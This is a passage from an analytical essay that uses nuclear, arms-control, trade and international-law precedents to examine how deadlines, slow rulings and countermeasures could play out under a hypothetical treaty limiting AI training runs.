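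Trump says he would attack Iran again. In his defence, the attacks ruined enrichment plants, and nobody knows what Iran would have done with them otherwise. But the United States and Israel now know much less about Iran's uranium than they did on 12 June 2025, so they might discover a secret attempt to build a bomb later than they would have before the attacks.

### North Korea, 1993–94

North Korea accepted full IAEA inspections in 1992 and declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

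North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. It stayed in the treaty but still did not let inspectors into the two sites.

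The more dangerous deadline came in May 1994, when North Korea began removing about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors select and measure the rods they needed. By early June the IAEA had lost its best chance to work out the reactor's history from the fuel. The rods also contained enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. They had to cool before North Korea could extract the plutonium, so the United States had weeks or months to respond.

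The US Defense Department prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon. It expected the attack to destroy the reactor but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would fire on Seoul. The American government pursued UN sanctions first, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. On 16 June, President Clinton was meeting his advisers about sending more troops when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter that he would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay.

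The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and its plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. It did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until much of the work on the new reactors was done.

This left the IAEA's original question unanswered for years. The exchange was sensible because the old plutonium was enough for one or two bombs at most, while the fuel rods and a working reactor could have supplied many more. In terms of the time condition, the deal lengthened *T* by stopping the work that the Americans feared most, but it did not shorten *P*.

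The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make bomb material. The United States stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It then extracted plutonium from fuel rods stored since 1994, and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

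Critics can fairly say that the deal left the rods in North Korea and did not stop the enrichment work. But the United States avoided a war that could have killed a great many people, and North Korea's first nuclear test came 12 years after the crisis. Whether the deal failed depends partly on how many bombs North Korea would have built in those years without it.

### Did slow procedures cause the attacks?

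If slow procedures caused these attacks, faster ones should have prevented them. The history of each decision gives some idea of whether they would have.

| Case | What set the deadline | Signs of an earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Iraq's plan to start the reactor; Israel's election | Israel's cabinet approved an attack in principle in October 1980 |
| Iraq, 2003 | The American military build-up | British notes from July 2002 record that Washington saw military action as inevitable |
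| Iran, 2025 | Trump's 60 days; Iran's growing uranium stock | Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 |
| North Korea, 1994 | The removal and cooling of the fuel rods | The United States planned an attack but kept negotiating |

Before each of the three attacks, at least one attacking government had been preparing for months. These preparations are weaker evidence than the British notes, because armies also plan attacks they never carry out, as the North Korean case shows. The notes describe what officials in Washington already expected four months before the inspections resumed.

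A quicker procedure would probably not have prevented Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel distrusted the inspections themselves, and the IAEA's favorable view of Iraq had not reassured it. In 2025, Israel attacked Iran on the day inspectors were due to visit the country's new plant. That visit could not have settled what Iran intended to do with its uranium, and Israel might have lost the advantage of surprise by waiting. Still, with the visit due that day, it is hard to argue that Israel attacked because the inspectors would take too long.

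Iran's case also shows that a ruling can make an attack easier. The board's finding gave Israel and the United States an official statement that Iran had broken its obligations, and there was no prospect of the Security Council acting on it. The Business Times points out that military action has followed IAEA findings twice, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext. The dates alone can't prove that the finding influenced Israel, because Trump's 60-day deadline expired at the same time.

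The speed of inspections may have mattered most in Iraq. If Blix had reported in February 2003 that he had accounted for the missing weapons, Bush might still have gone to war, but the British government would have found it harder to win the vote in Parliament on 18 March. Because the inspections were unfinished, supporters of the war could argue that Iraq was still hiding something, and their opponents had no ruling to cite in response.

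Slow procedure does not seem to have been the main cause of any of the three attacks. It had more effect on when governments attacked and how easily they could defend the attack to allies and voters. This suggests that a fast ruling under an AI treaty would do most to restrain governments that are undecided or need support from others. A government that has already made up its mind, or does not believe the inspectors, may act no matter how quickly they work.

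North Korea differs from the other cases mainly in how much harm an attack was expected to cause. American leaders had strong evidence of a violation and faced a real physical deadline, but they kept talking, partly because a war would have been so destructive. They also had something to offer that got North Korea to halt the work creating the deadline. Israel, by contrast, expected little retaliation in 1981 and was not negotiating with Iraq.

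### The disputes nobody remembers

These four cases are famous because they led to war or came close to it, and a sample of famous cases makes waiting look rarer than it is. A dispute in which everyone waited for the inspectors and then accepted their findings is harder for historians to find than an air raid, because it may leave little more than a few IAEA documents.

In 2004, for example, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The IAEA investigated, and its board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. No government threatened to bomb South Korea. The case was easier than Iran's because South Korea was an American ally and cooperated, but it belongs in any count of how states respond to violations.

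The famous cases can mislead because they leave out disputes that ended without an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 disputes had slow procedures and three of them ended in an attack. Someone who studied only those three would find a slow procedure every time and might blame the delay, even though the risk of attack was 6%. To find out whether speed mattered, they would also need the attack rate for disputes with fast procedures. If that were also 6%, speed would have made no difference.

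One partial remedy is to study attacks that governments considered and rejected. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that attacks are relatively rare. For instance, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, but the United States held back and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Even this wider group leaves out disputes that never became serious enough for anyone to propose an attack.

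Secrecy can also hide cases where states did not wait. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, became public in 2010 only because security researchers found it on computers outside its target. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. If it had stayed hidden, states would seem to have been more patient before 2010 than they were. This matters for AI because Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to prefer covert sabotage to bombing, and successful sabotage might never become public.

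### How far do nuclear sites resemble data centres?

A large data centre, like a reactor or an enrichment plant, is slow to build, hard to hide and possible to disable. B might also respond to an attack as Iraq did after 1981, by continuing its programme in secret with more money.

The end of an AI training run would be a deadline much like Osirak's, but stricter. Israel could have bombed the reactor after Iraq started it, at the risk of spreading radioactive material. Once State B has finished training a model and copied the weights elsewhere, bombing the data centre would not remove the model and could only reduce the number of chips available to run it. State A would therefore have more reason to act before the end of the run than Israel had to act before the reactor started.

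The weights are more like Iran's enriched uranium, which seems largely to have survived the destruction of the plants that made it. An attack can wreck the equipment and leave the attacker unsure where the uranium or the weights are. But Iran can't copy its uranium and would need a working enrichment plant to bring it to weapons grade, whereas B could run its finished model on any suitable computers it still had.

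Mistakes would also be harder to discover than in Iraq, where the Americans could search after the invasion and establish that the stockpiles were not there. If A destroyed B's data centre, it might also destroy the records of what the chips had been doing. A and the governments deciding whether to support it might never learn whether the attack had stopped a forbidden run or ordinary commercial work.

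Data centres contain no nuclear fuel, so attacking one would not cause the contamination that worried Begin. But the United States and China, which have most to fear from each other's AI, both have nuclear weapons, and Iraq and Iran had none when they were attacked. An attack by either on the other would therefore be far more dangerous. Of these four cases, North Korea in 1994 is probably the nearest to a dispute between the United States and China, because fear of the war that might follow gave the American and North Korean governments a strong reason to keep talking.

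## Do deadlines in an agreement cause a rush to act first?

In the four cases above, the deadlines came mostly from reactors, armies and presidents. Agreements also set implementation deadlines, which parties can plan around. A party may hurry to do something before a ban makes it illegal, or use a remedy because it will soon lose the right to. One of its own projects may also be due to reach a forbidden stage on a known date.

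### Testing before a ban begins

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons. On 31 March the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower (1958) replied in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* that the Soviet Union had only just finished "a series of tests of unprecedented intensity". The Soviet government had also kept the option of testing again if the United States went ahead with a series it had already announced, which the United States did.

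On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began. The three governments set the talks for 31 October, which gave their laboratories ten weeks' notice. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, counts the tests as follows:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
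| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between 12 September and 30 October 1958, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada, more than in the whole of 1957. At least 13 of these took place in the last 15 days. Eisenhower later said the series was still unfinished when it stopped. The Soviet Union had also resumed testing and tested intensively in the Arctic throughout October.

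The deadline explains only part of the increase. The United States had planned its earlier Pacific tests before anyone agreed on a date. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes the record year partly to the general acceleration of the arms race, but also says the approaching moratorium led the laboratories to rush as many types of device as possible to the test site.

The rush to test almost ended the moratorium as it began. In a government statement attached to Sobolev's *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (1958), the Soviet Union accused the United States and Britain of trying to gain military superiority through "a hasty series of tests". It counted about 50 American explosions since its announcement in March and claimed the right to match the American and British total one for one. It then tested on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had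 started.

Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) declared on 7 November that the Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would keep to the moratorium for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well, although it had run far fewer tests than the United States. If Eisenhower had resumed testing in response to the Soviet tests, the moratorium would have lasted a week.

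In its statement, the Soviet Union also complained that a year was just long enough to analyse the last tests and prepare the next ones. This was partly propaganda, but a short ban does hold the parties back less if they have just collected a lot of data. An AI laboratory that finished several large training runs before a one-year ban could spend much of that year studying the results.

When the year was nearly over, Eisenhower extended the American suspension by two months despite objections from the Defense Department, according to *Time*. The suspension lapsed on 31 December 1959. *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* said that the United States was free to test again but would announce any resumption first. None of the three powers tested for another 20 months, so the expiry did not cause a rush.

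The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, by Burr and Montford (2003), recounts that the United States followed with underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. When the Soviet Union resumed, the moratorium no longer had an end date, so neither side knew when it would need to be ready to test, and whichever side resumed first had a head start.

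#### France and China, 1995–96

In May 1995, NPT members called for a complete test ban by the end of 1996. Only China was still testing. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, France and Britain in 1991, and the United States in 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

On 13 June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out eight more tests between September 1995 and May 1996 and then sign the treaty. He said France needed the tests to make sure its weapons were safe and reliable, and to develop computer simulations that would replace testing. France carried out six tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, and stopped early after protests around the world.

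China tested on 15 May 1995, four days after the NPT conference agreed to the 1996 target. It tested again in August 1995 and in June 1996, when it announced that it would carry out one more test before September and then stop. It carried out that test on 29 July 1996 and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

France's tests are good evidence of a deadline effect, because France had stopped testing for four years, then started again and gave the coming ban as the reason. China's tests are much weaker evidence, because two a year was close to its normal rate. It had carried out two in 1992, one in 1993 and two in 1994. The treaty may have determined when China stopped without making it test any faster.

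These last tests were legal, and they probably made it easier for both governments to persuade their armed forces to accept a permanent ban. France's signature was arguably well worth six explosions. The same bargain could be much more dangerous with AI, because a test only adds to what a state knows about its weapons, while a last training run could produce the system the treaty is meant to prevent.

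### Using a remedy before it expires

Snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the nuclear deal was formally adopted. Britain, France and Germany started the deal's complaints procedure in January 2020 but did not go to the Security Council until more than five and a half years later, 51 days before the expiry.

The Council had 30 days to vote after a notification, so if the notification came after 18 September, that period would have run past the expiry. The Europeans also preferred to finish before October, when Russia was due to chair the Council, so they had to act by about the end of August.

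In July and August 2025, the Europeans first offered to extend the deadline for a short period, later specified as up to six months, if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not meet these conditions and denied that the Europeans had any right to use snapback. On 28 August, the Europeans notified the Council.

| Date (2025) | Event |
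|---|---|
| 12 August | The three governments write that they are ready to use snapback by the end of the month |
| 28 August | They notify the Security Council, which starts the 30 days |
| 19 September | A resolution to continue sanctions relief fails, with 4 votes in favour and 9 against |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension fails by the same margin |
| 27 September | The sanctions return in the evening, New York time |
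| 18 October | Iran, Russia and China declare that Resolution 2231 has expired |

Iran, Russia and China argued that the notification was invalid. They said the United States had broken the deal first by leaving it, and that the Europeans had neither delivered the promised economic benefits nor properly completed the complaints procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in 2020, and that Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. The Europeans were still able to restore the sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise them, which made them much less effective.

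Besides the expiry date, the Europeans had a new grievance in August, because Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June strikes. But they had put up with Iran exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. The approaching expiry best explains why they could not wait another few months to see whether the inspectors would return.

Both sides were willing to accept a six-month delay in principle. The Europeans wanted Iran to do something in return, while Russia and China proposed a delay without those conditions. Without agreement, the 2015 text still applied, and the Europeans would lose snapback on 18 October unless the Council extended it. Waiting therefore meant a definite loss for them, even if they thought talks might succeed.

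The MIRI draft contains a much shorter deadline of this kind. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training or chip clusters, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China could each veto that approval. If the emergency limit targeted B and B could veto its approval, A would have a reason to act before day 30, while B's work was still restricted.

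### When a project's schedule meets a treaty's limit

In 2000 the United States was planning a defence against long-range missiles that included a powerful radar on Shemya, a small island at the western end of Alaska's Aleutian chain. The United States had signed the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union, and Russia had since taken over the Soviet Union's role in it. The treaty banned a defence of the whole country and allowed each side only one missile-defence site. The American site was in North Dakota.

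The Pentagon wanted the system ready by 2005 because it feared that North Korea might by then have a missile able to reach the United States. Shemya's weather allows building for only a few months a year, so the government would have to award contracts in the autumn of 2000 and begin construction in the spring of 2001. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. If starting to build the radar in May 2001 counted as a breach, the United States would have to give notice in November 2000, the month of its presidential election.

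The government therefore needed to know which stage of construction would break the treaty. Its lawyers considered several answers, including that the breach might begin when workers poured the concrete foundation, or only when they started to install the structure that would carry the radar. The later reading would have allowed a season's work before anyone had to decide about the treaty. Russia objected to the project at any stage. The United States was also in an awkward position because in the 1980s it had accused the Soviet Union of violating the same treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk that was still under construction.

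President Clinton postponed the decision on 1 September 2000. Two of the three attempts to intercept a missile had failed, and he wanted more time to consult allies and Russia. He also said that the system would probably not be ready until 2006 or 2007 even if he approved it at once, and that his successor could decide the following year without delaying it further. The autumn deadline for choosing between the treaty and the defence was therefore less strict than the schedule had implied.

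His successor, George W. Bush, wanted a larger system. In July 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that the testing programme would run into the treaty's limits within months. In October the Pentagon postponed some tracking tests because they might have violated the treaty. On 13 December Bush gave notice of withdrawal. Finke notes that Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, and the changes since the Soviet collapse. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later, work began on missile silos at Fort Greely, Alaska.

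The United States never built the planned radar on Shemya. Instead, it upgraded an older one there and put a new one on a floating platform. North Korea first successfully tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, 12 years after the date on which the original schedule was based.

Bush had campaigned for missile defence and would probably have left the treaty anyway, so the schedule didn't force the withdrawal by itself. But it did add a series of deadlines to a general disagreement, and by each one the government had to choose whether to delay the project. It delayed twice while it remained a party, and left lawfully when it no longer wanted to delay. That is more encouraging than a secret breach, though Russia responded the day after the treaty ended by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty.

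The legal question raised by Shemya, which step counts as the breach, could be harder to settle in an AI treaty. B might buy chips, build a data centre, collect training data and test its software on small runs without exceeding a limit on training. Treating only the final run as a breach would give A almost no warning, but treating the earlier steps as breaches too would forbid much of what an ordinary cloud-computing company does.

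### Start and end dates in AI proposals

Finke proposes a five-year agreement that would limit training. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which governments could safely relax the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedents in older treaties. But Finke warns that developers confident the agreement will not be renewed could use the time before it expires to prepare for a bigger effort. The parties might then have to extend the restrictions to cover those preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Finke also expects the end date to become a focus for lobbying, because everyone with an interest in the decision would know when governments would make it.

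Japan similarly prepared to exceed a treaty limit on battleships while still obeying it. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty barred countries from building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan's navy began design studies for a much larger ship in the autumn of 1934, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and Japan started building the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

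For AI, preparations of this kind would reduce *T*, the breakout time. Suppose B had 10,000 H100s when the agreement began and 100,000 when it expired, all of them declared and doing permitted work. The time B would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from 117 days at the start to 12 at the end, even though B never broke the limit on training. If A expected this, it might start its own expansion early or leave before the five years were up.

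The default outcome under Finke's proposal makes the problem worse. The agreement ends unless the parties agree on new conditions or an extension, so a government that wants it to end only has to refuse. A would have to judge months in advance whether B was likely to refuse. A's best evidence would be B's new data centres, but B might be building them only because it doubted A.

The MIRI draft avoids this particular rush by having no end date, but its start date could still cause one. The ceiling on new training would not cover existing models, so a developer that finished a very large run the day before the agreement took effect could keep the result, while one that needed another week would have to stop. As in 1958, the laboratories would know from public negotiations roughly how long they had.

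#### Phasing in the declarations

Article V of the draft gives each party 120 days to declare its covered chip clusters (those with more than 16 H100-equivalents) and move them into monitored sites. Scher and colleagues also discuss doing this in stages, starting with the largest data centres, to match the pace at which inspectors and intelligence services could expand their work. But they warn that a staged approach might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

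An appendix to the draft nevertheless sets out a staged schedule. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take up to two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in Article V.

The risk in each stage comes from the largest clusters that inspectors have not yet reached. Under the draft's own assumptions about chip speed, such a cluster could finish several forbidden runs before its turn came:

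| Largest cluster not yet monitored | Inspectors' deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Complete runs before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 10,000 H100s | Day 10 | 28 hours | 8 |
| Just under 1,000 H100s | Day 100 | 12 days | 8 |
| Just under 100 H100s | End of year 2 | 117 days | 6 |

These runs would be illegal from the first day, and the figures apply only if nobody notices the runs. B could also gain time by splitting a large cluster into smaller ones, though the draft forbids this. Dividing a cluster of 9,000 chips into ten would move the monitoring deadline from day 10 to day 100.

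Scher and colleagues try to reduce the danger by having governments start work before the agreement takes effect. Authorities should already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s, and on the first day staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Aircraft would watch for suspicious movements. These measures should work better against a company that hides chips from its own government than against a government that hides them itself.

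With a single deadline for everyone, states could still use all 120 days to hide chips. Starting with the largest clusters is probably better, because most AI chips are in relatively few places and those places could do the most damage in a week. But a state could use the published schedule to decide which of its chips to hide.

### How developers and lawmakers responded to the EU's dates

The European Union's AI Act is a law rather than a treaty, but it shows how published dates can affect AI developers' decisions. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. They require developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with further duties for the most powerful models. Developers had two more years to comply for models put on the market before that date, which gave them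 an incentive to release early.

There is no public evidence that any developer moved a release forward for this reason. Developers released several new models in July 2025, but they were releasing models almost every month. Some of the most prominent releases missed the date by days and so did not qualify for the extra two years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

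This is weak evidence about a treaty, because the developers had little to gain from rushing. The Act did not forbid the models, the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026, and later models would have to meet the same rules. A ban on training above a certain size would be much closer to a ban on nuclear tests. Release dates are also a poor measure of work inside a company, which might speed up a project and still miss the deadline.

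The EU instead moved the date for another group of rules, the Act's stricter duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help choose job applicants or control safety functions in machinery. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards explaining how to meet the duties, but they ran late. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, so without them many companies would have had to guess how to comply.

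In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin once the Commission confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, or on final dates if that took too long. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists them as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which postpones the duties by 16 and 12 months. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

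The postponement spared companies from rushing, possibly for nothing, to comply with unclear rules. It also rewarded companies that had waited, while those that had prepared on time bore costs they could have put off. As a result, companies may take the new dates less seriously, particularly if the standards are late again.

An AI treaty could easily run into the same difficulty, since the tools for monitoring chips are also unfinished. But postponing its limits would allow the dangerous work to continue, and a state close to finishing a large training run would benefit most. The EU could change its law by majority vote, while under the MIRI draft the United States and China would both have to agree to a new date. Governments can all want more time and still fail to agree on the terms, as happened in the Security Council in September 2025.

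## What may a state lawfully do while a dispute is pending?

If governments cannot agree to move a deadline, a state that suspects a violation still has to decide what it may do before anyone rules on it. An AI treaty could specify this. Otherwise general international law would apply, and its requirements are very different for a trade restriction, a suspension of the treaty and a bombing raid.

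### Countermeasures

A needs no legal excuse for a step that breaks no obligation to B. Lawyers call such a step retorsion, and examples include many embargoes and cuts in voluntary aid. If A has never promised to sell chips to B, it can stop selling them on 10 April, even if its evidence against B is weak.

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step that a state may take in response to another state's breach, such as withholding something it owes that state under a treaty. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, drafted with a detailed commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

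Under Article 52, A must first call on B to stop the violation and make amends. It must also notify B of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it can do all this on the same day. If A needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, it can take them before giving that notice. The Commission had in mind a state that empties its accounts in A's banks as soon as it learns of the planned countermeasures, and suggested that A could respond by temporarily freezing assets.

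Even in urgent cases, a state must make the initial demand, so purely covert action is hard to reconcile with the article. Some governments read the rules more loosely. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said his government did not accept that it must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion.

Countermeasures must not involve force. They must aim to bring B back into compliance, be proportionate to the injury, and be reversible as far as possible. Freezing B's funds would be easier to defend than burning out its chips, which A couldn't undo if B turned out to be innocent. Much of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect would therefore be hard to justify as a countermeasure.

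A disproportionate response can be unlawful even when the other side broke the agreement first. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, held that Hungary had breached the agreement but that the diversion was still unlawful. The court found that depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river was out of proportion to the injury Czechoslovakia had suffered.

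A also acts at its own risk, because its countermeasure is itself a breach if B has not broken the treaty, even if A had good reason to suspect B. In the earlier model, with a 30% chance that B was guilty, A should wait no longer than 10.6 days for a ruling. If A also had to pay B 100 when B was innocent, acting would cost A 170 on average, and the longest wait it should accept would rise to about 23.5 days. The rule would lengthen the wait only if A expected to have to pay, and often no court has the power to make A pay.

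In 2023, after Russia suspended the New START arms treaty, the United States took countermeasures. It stopped sending Russia notifications about its missiles and launchers and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It warned Russia in advance, offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again, and kept to the treaty's limits on weapons. Russia had still not let inspectors back when the treaty expired in February 2026.

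### Acting while talks continue

The best-known ruling on countermeasures during negotiations came from a dispute between France and the United States over air services. In 1978 the American airline Pan Am announced flights from the US west coast to Paris on which passengers would change to a smaller plane in London. France objected that its 1946 air agreement with the United States did not allow this, according to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016).

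On 2 May French police sent a Pan Am flight back to London with its passengers still on board. Two days later the United States proposed binding arbitration, according to Quimbee's *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946*. The American authorities also prepared to stop Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July. On 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement, and the ban never took effect.

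The award of 9 December 1978, published by the United Nations as *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, allowed Pan Am to change planes as long as the journey remained one continuous service. The three arbitrators also found unanimously that the United States had been entitled to take countermeasures. They found no rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially when the state taking them offers a quicker way to settle the dispute. But they warned that countermeasures could escalate a conflict and should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

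The arbitrators thought a state mostly loses the right to start new countermeasures once a tribunal is ready to act and can order interim measures. Until then it keeps that right, even if both sides have already agreed to arbitration.

The International Law Commission later adopted a narrower bar on countermeasures. They must stop only if the violation has ended and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both parties. They can resume if the accused state fails to take part in good faith, for example by ignoring an interim order. A political body such as the UN Security Council does not count as a tribunal, and a treaty council made up of governments probably wouldn't either.

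If the treaty banned only training, B's violation would arguably end on 29 June, when the run finished. A might then have to lift its countermeasures just as B acquired the model. Drafters could avoid this by also banning possession of an unlawfully trained model, so that the breach continued for as long as B kept it.

The American threat seems to have helped bring France to arbitration, which began within ten weeks of the turned-back flight. The arbitrators then took 151 days to decide, longer than B's whole training run.

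### Interim orders and the LaGrand case

Courts can act much faster if they only have to preserve the situation until they decide the case. In 1984 an Arizona court sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for murder. A treaty required American officials to tell the brothers that they could ask the German consulate for help, but the officials had not done so. Germany learned of the case from the brothers in 1992.

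On 19 January 1999 the German consulate learned that Arizona planned to execute Karl on 24 February and Walter on 3 March. Germany's leaders wrote to oppose the executions but did not mention the treaty until 22 February. Arizona executed Karl two days later.

On the evening of 2 March Germany applied to the International Court of Justice. The next day, without hearing the American side, the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent Walter LaGrand's execution until the case was over. The State Department forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment. Her clemency board had recommended a 60-day delay, but she let the execution go ahead. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, partly because Germany had applied so late, and Arizona executed LaGrand that day.

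In *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice held by 13 votes to 2 that the United States had breached the interim order the Court had issued 847 days earlier. The judges reasoned that interim orders exist to protect the rights at stake until the final judgment, which they could not do if the parties were free to ignore them. The Court's inability to enforce an order did not mean that the order had no legal force. The judges accepted that American officials had very little time, but thought they could at least have asked the governor to wait.

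In 2001, the International Court of Justice found for the first time that its interim orders were binding, according to its press release *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (2001). States had often ignored earlier orders. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) lists four examples, including the case over the American diplomats held hostage in Tehran in 1979.

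The LaGrand judgment established that provisional measures ordered by the International Court of Justice are binding, but states can still disobey them. Ukraine applied to the Court two days after Russia invaded in February 2022. Eighteen days after the application, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them.

If A could get an order as quickly as Ukraine did, it would have one by 28 April, 62 days before B's run ends and more than two months before the treaty council rules on 9 July. But the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority over that kind of dispute. The United States withdrew in 2005 from the agreement that had let Germany bring the LaGrand case, and neither it nor China accepts the Court's authority in general. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause giving some court or panel the power to make interim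 orders.

### When a national law sets an earlier date

A country's own laws may also limit how long its government can wait. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 requires the US Trade Representative to investigate certain unfair practices by other countries. In a dispute under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, the Trade Representative had to decide within 18 months whether the other country had violated American rights.

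WTO members have promised not to make such findings themselves before the WTO's procedure ends. According to the WTO's report on the case (DS152), Japan argued that this procedure normally takes 18.5 months. American law could therefore require a finding about two weeks before the international ruling. The European Commission's *WT/DS152* summarises the European Union's complaint that American law's strict time limits did not allow the United States to keep its WTO promises.

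In December 1999, the panel found that the wording of the statute was a serious problem even if no official ever used it to make an early finding, because the threat alone could discourage trade. It gave the example of two farmers who have agreed to take every trespassing dispute to the police and the courts. One then puts up a sign warning that trespassers may be shot on sight. He hasn't shot anyone, but his neighbour can no longer safely use the land near the boundary.

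The United States still won. When Congress approved the WTO agreements, it also approved an official statement that the Trade Representative would base any finding of a violation on the WTO's own rulings. American lawyers repeated this commitment to the panel. Because the Trade Representative could meet the statutory deadline without finding a violation, the panel concluded that the commitment had removed the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* records that the United States was in compliance. But the panel warned that its conclusion would not hold if the United States abandoned the commitment.

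In a separate dispute over bananas, the United States acted before the WTO had authorised retaliation. On 3 March 1999, the day of Walter LaGrand's execution, it made importers of certain European goods liable for possible duties of 100%. The authorisation came 47 days later, on 19 April. In 2000 another panel held that the March measure had broken WTO rules, but the measure had already ended.

An AI dispute could raise the same problem. Suppose A's national law required sanctions within 60 days of a suspected violation. The treaty's procedure takes 90 days, so A's government would have to break either that law or a promise to await the ruling. A public commitment like the American one might solve this, but only if the law left officials some discretion.

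WTO members have largely given up their general right to take countermeasures in trade disputes in exchange for a dispute procedure, which is reasonable while the procedure works. But since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, so a losing state can block many rulings by appealing. An AI treaty that banned countermeasures would need a rule for what happens if its own dispute procedure stops working.

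### Suspending or leaving the treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, contains the general rules on ending treaties. Article 60 lets a state respond to a "material breach", which means an unauthorised repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run above the ceiling would almost certainly qualify.

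In a treaty between two states, the innocent party can then seek to suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other members can do so by unanimous agreement. One member can also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every member's position. Arms control treaties are the usual example, because each state disarms on the condition that the others do too.

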